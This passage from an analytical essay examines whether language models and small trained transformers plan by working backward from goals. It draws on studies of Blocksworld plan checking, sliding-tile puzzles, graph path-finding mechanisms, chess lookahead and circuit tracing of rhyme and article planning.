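(1 if it is true at the start, otherwise 0) + (times an action made it true) − (times an action made it false).

The count is 1 if the fact now holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the broken plan above, "hand empty" starts at 1 and unstacking C lowers it to 0, so picking up B must fail. Counting works only if every listed effect changes something, as in Blocksworld. Suppose one action can add red balls to a bag that already has some, and another removes all the red balls. Two additions followed by one removal give a count of 1, even though no red balls remain. The checker then has to find the last action that affected the fact. Sarrof and colleagues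 prove that, in domains where counting works, transformers can learn to check plans longer than any they trained on, under a formal model of training. In some other domains they should not be expected to, and the experimental results were consistent with this.

### Sliding tiles

In the 8-puzzle, the player puts eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three grid by sliding them into the one gap. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to four models without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included examples of a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across three kinds of prompt, and it usually failed by making an illegal move.

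The models often presented a sequence as a solution without detecting the illegal move in it. In one run, the first seven moves were legal, but the eighth slid a tile diagonally. The researchers restored the board to its last legal position, identified the illegal move, and gave the model the length of the shortest solution. It then solved the puzzle in 12 moves. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% with this kind of help and up to three more attempts. Like GPT-4 in Blocksworld, it could often continue correctly after someone else found the error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, restoring the board without explaining the error raised the success rate to 18%, as much as any feedback did, so most of the benefit may have come from the accurate board.

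In a last experiment, Schepanowski and Ling listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, which ended the attempt. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that planning is weak even when the model doesn't have to work out which moves are legal. But each prompt gave only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model had no record of earlier positions beyond the last one, or of any plan it had begun. It could have looped by starting a different workable plan on each turn. The result does show that these models didn't find a shortest solution on every turn, because a model that did would never have looped.

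Starting from a correct position matters because errors can lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates, from a partly subjective reading of agents' records, that something like this happened in 48% of failures in a set of simulated household tasks and 33% in a set of shopping tasks. Recovering from an error requires planning from a bad position. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, but recovered consistently when they looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions. Bohnet and colleagues found similar evidence in Mystery Blocksworld, where self-critique with voting raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success from 22.3% to 37.8%. A perfect checker did no better, so the model's difficulty was in finding a new plan after it had rejected the old one.

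### Does means-end inference require checking?

People often act on a plan without checking it, and none of the four conditions includes a check. Papineau works out that he should walk to Camden Town and puts on his shoes without going back over the route, but he has still reasoned from his end to the means. Backward search doesn't need a separate check either, because any plan it completes is valid by construction.

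Not checking a plan is therefore weak evidence against means-end inference. Being unable to check one when asked is stronger evidence, because a planner that represented what its steps achieve could use the same information to check them. GPT-4's rejection of nearly every valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld is thus much stronger evidence against means-end inference than Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure to check carefully without instructions.

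Whether a planner should check depends on how far it can trust its picture of the world. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare their agents to what Kinny and Georgeff called "bold" agents, which carry out a plan without reconsidering it. Their agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. An agent that planned well could reasonably have been bold, since only its own actions changed anything in the test. But the best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, while the same model solved 77.5% when it wrote a whole plan in advance. The agents could have made a complete plan before acting, so acting step by step didn't have to make the tasks harder. The agents also rarely recognised impossible goals. Across their tests and those in which models wrote whole plans, models identified an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts.

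Checking plans accurately doesn't establish means-end inference. The plan validator VAL checks plans perfectly but never chooses an action. GPT-5's accuracy as a judge is good evidence that it can represent how steps lead to a goal, but it could still generate its own plans without using that ability.

The case is different when the check decides which plan the model gives. Suppose a model recalls a plan for the three blocks, notices that it can't pick up B while holding C, and so writes another plan. The first plan may have been pure retrieval, but the model keeps the second because its steps reach the goal. This is a short forward search that can meet all four conditions. It also comes close to meeting the taking condition, since the model judges that the steps support the goal before settling on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 49.8% to 85.5% is good evidence that this happened in many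 of Bohnet and colleagues' trials, because a critic that ignored the preconditions could hardly have done almost as well as a perfect one.

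## What do transformers trained to find paths learn to do?

Large language models are too complicated for anyone to trace every step by which one finds a plan. Researchers therefore also train small transformers on a single planning task and examine their internal computations. These networks have the same basic architecture as language models, so they show which planning methods that architecture can learn.

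The usual task is to find a path through a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way connections (edges). The prompt lists the edges and names a start and a goal, and the network outputs the nodes along a path from the start to the goal. In planning terms, each edge is an action whose precondition is being at the node where the edge begins and whose effect is being at the node where it ends.

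### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes each. A tree is a graph that branches out from one root, with exactly one edge leading into every other node. The network had to write the path from the root to a given end point, and it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

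A seven-node tree can illustrate how the network did this. Suppose the prompt lists the edges 2→5, 4→1, 6→7, 2→3, 4→6 and 6→2, with node 4 as the start and node 5 as the goal. The network first has to choose between nodes 1 and 6.

| Layer | What the network does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Records with each edge's end node where the edge began; copies the goal, 5, to the last position in the prompt |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at 5, and adds 2 |
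| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at 2, and adds 6 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends at 6, and adds 4, the start |

The backward search from the goal reached the start through node 6, so the network writes 6. To choose between 2 and 7 next, it searches backward from the goal again. A search from the start might have tried node 1 first and hit a dead end, but a backward search has no branches to choose between because only one edge leads into each node.

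Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a causal intervention. If layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree with the same node in that position. They made such swaps for the outputs of each layer's attention, which moves information between tokens. The network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges.

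Since the first layer does only preparatory work, a network with *L* layers can climb at most *L* − 1 edges. For longer paths, this network also climbed from several other nodes at once, stored the partial paths at tokens it no longer needed, such as commas, and then joined them. When the researchers altered the stored paths, the network's choices changed significantly only if the goal was more than five edges away. As a last resort, the network favoured next nodes that led to other nodes over dead ends, regardless of the goal.

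### Merging what each node can reach

Climbing one edge per layer is slow. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found networks that used a faster method, on graphs where several edges can lead into the same node. Each node's activations held the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If 6 leads to 2 and 2 leads to 5, for example, one merge gives the information that 6 leads to 5. The distance covered can double with every layer, so *L* layers could in theory search up to

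2ᴸ steps ahead.

The network does this for every node at the same time, whether or not the node has anything to do with the goal.

Whether a network learned to search depended on its training graphs. Graphs generated simply at random rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then built graphs that required every amount of lookahead equally often and offered no useful shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on these was nearly perfect on all their test graphs. Another, trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps, managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Training had never required it to merge the largest sets available, so it hadn't learned to.

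As the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero, and larger networks did not learn more reliably. Training networks to write out their search step by step made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce robust search.

Part of the trouble may be that some training problems are too deep for the network. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied the simpler task of deciding whether two nodes are connected. It proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this when no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. The network learned the correct algorithm from training graphs within this limit, and a crude rule based on how many connections each node has from graphs beyond it. Standard transformers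 also learned the correct algorithm once the graphs that were too deep were removed from training. The depth limit probably doesn't explain all of Saparov and colleagues' result, because their eight-layer networks should in theory have had more layers than they needed.

### Paths that training never joined

In those experiments the prompt contained the whole graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead used one fixed graph and gave only a start and a goal in the prompt, so the network had to learn the graph from example paths during training. This is closer to how a language model picks up everyday knowledge about what leads to what.

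Wang and colleagues worked out what a simplified one-layer network learns from such data. At node *i*, with goal *t*, it scores each possible next node *k* as

score(*k*) = *M*(*i*, *k*) + *V*(*t*, *k*).

*M* is high if some training path went directly from *i* to *k*. *V* is high if *k* appeared after the start on a training path that ended at *t*. The network is therefore more likely to output a neighbour that led to this goal in training. The researchers also found both kinds of information in the weights of ordinary one-layer transformers.

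The method fails when the network has to join two paths. Suppose one training path runs from 1 through 2 to 3, and another from 3 through 4 to 5. To get from 1 to 5, the network should start with 2, but 2 never appeared on a path to 5, so the method doesn't favour it over any other neighbour of 1. Accuracy was much lower on problems like this, even in networks with six layers. Papineau's imagined primate had the same trouble combining what it knew.

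Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to next-token training, which pushes the network to match how often each next step appeared in the training paths. Inferring an unseen connection would worsen that match.

### The step that training skips

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, made a more general case against next-token training, using a task that looks trivial. The graph is a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from the start and the goal at the end of one arm. The network has to write out that arm. Only the first step involves a choice, since every later node has only one way forward.

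During next-token training, the network is given the correct path so far and predicts the next node. For every node after the first, it can look up the edge leaving the previous node without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, only its errors on the first node can train it to plan. To predict that node correctly, it has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and a partly correct trace doesn't improve its prediction. If there are *c* possible operations at each of *l* steps, training may have to find the one working combination among *c*ˡ.

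The networks fitted their training graphs perfectly, but on new stars with *d* arms they chose the right arm about 1/*d* of the time, no better than guessing. This happened with small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different kind of network. When the researchers supplied a random first node, most of the networks followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there.

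Brinkmann and colleagues also used next-token training, and their network did learn to plan. The difference is probably that a tree can branch at any node on the path, so looking up the next edge isn't enough. Choices close to the goal need only a short climb up the tree from the goal, which the network can learn first and then extend.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives much the same explanation for why the star is so hard, and shows that small changes make it learnable with next-token training. These include letting the goal be any node on the arm instead of always the last, hiding parts of the correct path during training, mixing arms of different lengths, and training on certain trees before testing on stars. Each change gives the network easier versions of the same problem. None worked well as the stars grew, but they show that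 next-token training doesn't rule out learning to look ahead.

The failure also disappears when the network has memorized the graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that transformers can store a star-shaped graph with tens of thousands of nodes in their weights, edge by edge, and then choose the right first step towards goals they had never been trained to reach, with up to 100% accuracy. To do this, they must have combined edges they learned separately. So the failure to join paths in *ALPINE* isn't a general limit on knowledge stored in weights, though it may be a limit for networks that learn only from whole paths.

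### Training networks to look ahead

The simplest remedy for the star is to have the network write the path backward, from the goal to the start. Each step is then a lookup, and Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even small networks trained from scratch could do it. But the researchers supplied the backward search themselves. They also tried hiding the whole correct path during training, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most networks couldn't learn even the training examples this way, but it worked on some of the easier stars, and one network they tracked during training learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

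Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On star-shaped graphs with two arms, a network trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy, while one trained to predict a single token stayed at 50%. Both still generated one token at a time when tested. In a simplified two-layer version, the first layer learned to pick out the goal and the second to find the node leading to it, so the network learned to work backward without being shown a backward path. Predicting the second token, which is the goal in the smallest star, directly trains the first layer to attend to the goal.

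The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On 3-SAT problems, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Another method, latent lookahead, has the network look ahead while it is in use as well as during training. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) fed a network's activations back in as input for several rounds before it wrote certain tokens, and trained each round to predict a token further ahead. Accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding blank tokens for extra computation left accuracy at 12.5%, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. On mazes, latent lookahead raised accuracy by only three percentage points, to 21.5%.

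### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program, not a system designed to test theories of planning. It normally combines a neural network with a search program, but the network can choose a move by itself. Its developers trained the network to favour the moves the search preferred in games the program played against itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers its own later moves when it runs without the search.

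The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In each, the winning line has at least three moves: the network's first move, the opponent's reply, and the network's second move. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board like a token, so the researchers could alter the activations for one square at a time. Altering those for the square where the second move would land reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among other squares with no obvious role in choosing the first move, even the most influential would have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe could also predict the second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

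This is good evidence that the network chooses some moves partly because of what they make possible later. It doesn't show how often the network does this, since Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need lookahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that its look-ahead behavior depends heavily on the position.

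The network can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer ranked highest. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but fell behind another move, often a quieter one, by the final layer. The signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still there, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. In these cases it had represented the link from the move to the win, but a general preference for caution determined the choice. Language models may fail in a similar way when they have the information that the car must be at the car wash and still recommend walking.

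Sandmann et al. also cite Bush et al. (2025) and Taufeeque et al. (2026) as evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban.

### Does the backward climb count as means-end inference?

On paths of up to five edges, Brinkmann and colleagues' network meets all four conditions. It represents the goal separately from the start, and its climb represents that 6 leads to 2 and that 2 leads to 5. The swapped outputs are strong evidence that this chain causes the choice. The choice must also change when the goal or the edges change, because the network solved nearly every new tree. The network doesn't meet the conditions when it merely avoids dead ends, because that rule ignores the goal.

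Unlike the fixed table-first recipe in Blocksworld, the network's climb consists of finding out what leads to what. If the edge 6→2 is replaced with 1→2, the climb passes through 1 and the network should write 1 first.

Frydenlund offers a different reason for doubt. In one experiment, networks learned which nodes began the arms of a star and which ended them, but usually couldn't match them up, although this only required following edges. He suggests that the task is hard because the network has to reconstruct the arm, and asks whether a problem with no real alternatives involves planning at all. I think it can, because tracing a single chain back from an end to something you can do now is the simplest kind of means-end inference. Aristotle's doctor still has to deliberate when only one treatment would work.

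This is a very limited kind of means-end inference, though. Each edge has only one precondition, and there is never a second goal to protect, so the network never faces a conflict between goals like the one in the three-block problem. There is also no reason to expect that it could use a new kind of rule, such as one that lets you enter node 2 only after visiting node 7.

Where merging works, Saparov and colleagues' networks also meet the conditions, even though they calculate what every node can reach and not just what the goal requires. The networks in *ALPINE* meet them at best for connections they have already seen, and their scores may only reflect learned associations between a goal and the nodes that preceded it in training. The chess network is hard to judge because it always has the same end. Jenner and colleagues showed that a later move influences an earlier one, but none of these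 studies tested whether the network's choices would change if it had a different end, such as losing quickly.

### From small networks to large ones

The small networks show that a transformer trained to predict the next token can work backward from a goal, but not that language models do so. The small networks were trained on a single task, often with shortcuts carefully removed, while ordinary text is full of shortcuts. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large models use similar mechanisms.

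Having enough layers for a method also doesn't mean that training will find it. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of at least 3, can look

1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps ahead, which makes 33 steps for eight layers. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained an eight-layer network to choose the first step on stars and found that it never learned to look more than three steps ahead. They trained it on only one arm length at a time, so it couldn't start with short arms and build up.

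Xu and colleagues gave the same task to large language models, so their study is the most direct comparison between small and large networks. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

| Model | Longest arms on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer network trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, with further training on the task | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, with further training on the task | 5 steps |
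| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Even these figures come from a lenient test, in which a model only had to do detectably better than chance. Increasing model size helped much more with additional arms than with longer ones. Yet some models found it harder to learn a method than to apply it. After learning one on shorter arms, they could use it on arms of up to eight steps, although training directly on six-step arms had taught them nothing.

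When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal before answering, the models solved 20-step arms after only 20 weight updates. Saparov and colleagues' pessimism about scale may therefore be more justified for planning inside the activations than for planning in a long written trace, which is how Gemini 3.1 Pro planned on large problems.

The large models' mistakes also suggest that they had learned to climb back from the goal. On arms longer than those it had trained on, Qwen 2.5-7B usually named a later node on the correct arm instead of the first, and this mistake made up 95% of its errors. A model that started at the goal and ran out of layers before it got back to the start would make the same mistake. But the extra training may have taught Qwen to work this way, so its errors don't show that it climbs back from a goal when it writes an ordinary plan.

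## Do language models work backwards from a goal inside the network?

Small transformers trained to find paths can learn to work backwards from a goal. To see whether full-sized language models do anything similar when they write without first writing out their reasoning, researchers have mostly studied rhyming poems, because a rhyming line is easier to write if you know its last word first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

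A model could improvise this line, writing sensible words until it neared the end and only then looking for a rhyme. Or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise.

It is hard to tell from the model's own units, because a single unit usually helps to represent many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network to imitate part of the model's calculations with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The method then has four steps:

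1. Run the model on the couplet and record which features are active at each token.
2. Trace back from "rabbit", measuring how much each feature contributed to later features and to the final word.
3. Discard the features that contributed little and group the rest by meaning.
4. Suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and see what it writes.

The last step, the causal intervention, matters most. The first three steps describe the substitute network, which only approximates the model, so they yield a hypothesis that the intervention has to test.

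The researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit" instead. In another test, they suppressed both words and boosted a feature for "green". This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

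The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", and these helped produce "like". Without "rabbit", the comparison disappeared. The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it normally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

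Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute network may have missed some of the model's plans. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter. The couplet is therefore good evidence that the model can plan a line, but not that it usually does.

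### Why predicting the word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built a definition on this experiment. They count a model as planning in its activations only if it has a representation, *r*, of a later word or concept that meets two requirements. In forward planning, *r* causes the model to write the later word:

P(later word | *r* intact) > P(later word | *r* removed).

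In backward planning, *r* also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one:

P(words that prepare for it | *r* intact) > P(words that prepare for it | *r* removed).

Backward planning can be a single step from "rabbit" to "like a". It doesn't require the repeated steps of backward search.

A probe that predicts the later word does not show that either requirement is met. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but writing them takes no planning. Probes can also find information that a model never uses, and the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from their grid-world agent may be an example.

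Even a representation that causes a later word may not amount to a plan. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning, but the model would presumably have written "is" anyway, since it can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

Much earlier work relied on decoding alone. *ParaScopes* (2025), which studies what activations encode about future text, itself credits circuit tracing with some of the strongest evidence for planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a decoder can read about future events in a story from what changes when researchers alter the activations.

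A language model's internal state could contain information about later words for two reasons, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model calculates something at one token that is useless there but will help later. In breadcrumbs, the model calculates only what helps with the current token, and this also happens to help later.

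To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which each token's calculations are adjusted only to improve that token's own prediction. Ordinary training also adjusts those calculations to improve predictions at later tokens. On an artificial task that required preparing numbers in advance, myopic networks did little or no better than a program that always answers zero, while ordinary ones did very well. On real text, a myopic model of GPT-2's design had an average prediction error of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary version and 5.33 for one that couldn't use its calculations at earlier tokens. Preparing for later tokens therefore helped a little, but breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of using earlier calculations. The benefit from preparation grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, the largest model tested.

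This is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem, because a representation of "rabbit" that helps the model choose "like" is useful for the current word and so would count as a breadcrumb. A model trained myopically might therefore still plan backward. The experiment measures whether a model gives up some performance on the current token to do better on later ones, not whether a planned later word influences the choice of an earlier one.

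### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with about the shortest plan possible. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" and then "accountant", so the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word it hasn't written yet. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but "a" is also the more common word. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest models always chose "a".

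Some of the smaller models had the answer but still failed to adjust an earlier word to fit it. In a second task, where four of five dogs had left, they could work out how many remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Causal interventions confirmed that the later word affected the choice of article. When the researchers removed features for "accountant" and similar words, the models chose "an" less often. When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, it chose "an" much more often, whereas boosting random features didn't help. The effect shrank when they stopped the boosted features from influencing other features. So the "accountant" features work largely through separate features for choosing the article, not just because they resemble "an" inside the network.

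Hanna and Ameisen found the same kind of mechanism for "an accountant" and "is 1 dog". The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", gave weaker results.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan? Metrics for Implicit Planning in LLMs*, found the effect in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over questions that suggest one noun, such as "eye", and over questions that suggest another, such as "heart". Adding the difference between the two averages to the model's activations at the question mark pushed it from one noun towards the other. In all 23 models, this also shifted the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen's threshold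 is higher because they measured how often a model gets the article right, while Maar and colleagues tested whether the planned noun influences the article at all.

Next-token training may explain why planning comes late. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. This resembles Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation of why networks fail on star-shaped graphs. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, though Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

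### Couplets and conflicting verdicts

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its circuits looked more like improvisation than Haiku's did. It showed little sign of a plan when it started the second line. Toward the end, features that represent nearing the end of a line became active, and the model drew on the first line for the rhyming sound.

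To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. Next, the researchers removed the last word from each steered line and from the model's original line, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. The steering had changed the earlier words, but those changes did not clearly prepare for the new ending.

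Researchers found some short-range backward planning in language models. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary children's stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase leading up to the word, and larger models did this more often.

Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about couplets. After a line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they pushed it towards words like "rain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead. To test whether the earlier words in the second line set up the rhyme, they hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and had the model supply it again. Every model supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been written under a push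 towards a different rhyme, the models supplied that rhyme at a similar rate.

The two teams' tests can disagree because Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it finished the line. With that push, the model can reach the rhyme even from an unhelpful line, so a helpful line can't do much better. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so their test would detect even slight preparation. But it may also count things that aren't planning. After a first line about the night, the model is likely to write a second line about the night, which could easily end in "light" without any plan. The lines written under a push are better evidence because their first lines had a different rhyme, but the push may have introduced some subject matter as well as the sound.

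An earlier study, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), set a stricter test. A feature had to promote a particular later word, and suppressing the feature early had to change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model had improvised. A model that planned for a sound without choosing a word could fail this test and still pass Maar and colleagues' test.

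Nainani and colleagues found that the same model sometimes plans when it writes code. Of 60 short programming tasks the model had solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second value. When it wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" it would need several tokens later to select the second value. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks; it also planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token.

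Ma and Rui (2026) asked in *Where's the Plan?* where a model keeps the rhyme while it writes. They tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced the activations at one position with activations from a prompt that had a different rhyme, such as "fear" in place of "fright". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

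| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The other models also had information about the rhyme there, at least at the largest sizes, but still relied on the first line's last word. This result is the couplet studies' most direct demonstration that being able to decode information from a model isn't evidence that the model uses it.

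In Gemma-3-27B, control over the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network. Five attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, caused most of this shift. Replacing only the information these heads carried from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the most effective layer. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is far too large to be sampling error.

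The other models in Ma and Rui's study may still plan, since a model could look back at "fright" for every word it writes and still choose each one to lead up to a rhyme. The high rate at the last word doesn't show that they do, because replacing "fright" there is much like giving the model a different line to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues found the same difference in location: pushing at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. The two studies therefore agree about where the rhyme is and differ mainly over what to call planning.

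### Is a rhyme an end?

Even if Haiku does write "like a starving" because "rabbit" is coming, it is unclear whether "rabbit" is an end and the rest of the line a means to it. Anthropic itself describes the second line as having to satisfy two constraints, which Lindsey and colleagues specify as rhyming and making sense. On this description, the model fits words to a pattern, as people do when filling in a crossword.

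The two descriptions can both be true, because a classical planner also looks for a sequence that satisfies constraints. But the earlier word is a means to the later one only if it helps bring it about, and "an" doesn't help bring about "accountant". A model can write "accountant" after "a" just as easily, though ungrammatically. Choosing "an" is like wearing black to a funeral, where you choose the clothes because of where you are going but they don't help you get there.

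"Like a" is a better candidate for a means. A line about hunger can sensibly end in "rabbit" only if something introduces a rabbit. The comparison does this, so in planning terms it supplies a precondition.

Haiku meets some of the four conditions in this case. It represented the end before writing any of the line, and its wording changed when the researchers changed the end. It is less clear whether it represented the link. "Rabbit" may have promoted "like a" only because names of animals often follow those words in the training text. The networks in *ALPINE* similarly favoured nodes that had come before the goal on training paths.

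An experimenter could test this by inventing a link between words, which is equivalent to adding a wiping rule to Blocksworld. The prompt might state that in this poem the word "beware" must come before every animal's name. If the model wrote "beware" before "rabbit", and suppressing "rabbit" at the line break removed both words, the model would be using the stated rule. Its training text offers little reason to connect the two words.

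"Rabbit" may also be a means to a further end, which is to rhyme. If so, the model should drop the word when it no longer serves the rhyme. Features for the sound did activate "rabbit", which fits this picture. But when the researchers injected "green" after a line ending in "light", the model wrote towards "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. A strong intervention on the activations might override a check that normally works, so this isn't decisive, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model rejects a planned word because it fails to rhyme.

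The couplet is therefore plausible evidence of one step of means-end inference. Planning how to stack blocks takes several such steps, because each move must be chosen to make the next one possible.

### What would show a chain of means?

Suppose block C is on A, E is on D, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The model must name the first move without writing out its reasoning, and the actions have invented names so that it can't recite a familiar plan. The right move is to unstack C, because A has to be clear before the hand can pick it up. If the model works backwards from the goal, it should represent the goal, then the need for A to be clear, and then the move. Researchers could look for the first two representations and test how they are connected.

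| What the researchers change | What a chain predicts |
|---|---|
| They replace the goal with "D on B" | The need becomes "D clear", and the model unstacks E |
| They replace only the need, with "D clear" | The model unstacks E, although its goal is still A on B |
| They replace the goal with "D on B" but hold the need at "A clear" | The model still unstacks C |
| They change the rules so that the hand can pick up a covered block | The need disappears, and the model picks up A |

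The third test is the most informative because a model that had learned a direct association between goals and first moves would change its move when the goal changed, even with the need held fixed. The fourth test shows whether the need depends on the rules or only tends to accompany the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network passed comparable tests that swapped its intermediate nodes, but every link in that network was of the same kind.

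Lindsey and colleagues ran something like the second test on a factual question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the representation of "Texas" with that of "California", it answered "Sacramento". Haiku can therefore take two dependent steps in its activations. But it used "Texas" to get from one fact to another, and didn't select it as a means to a goal.

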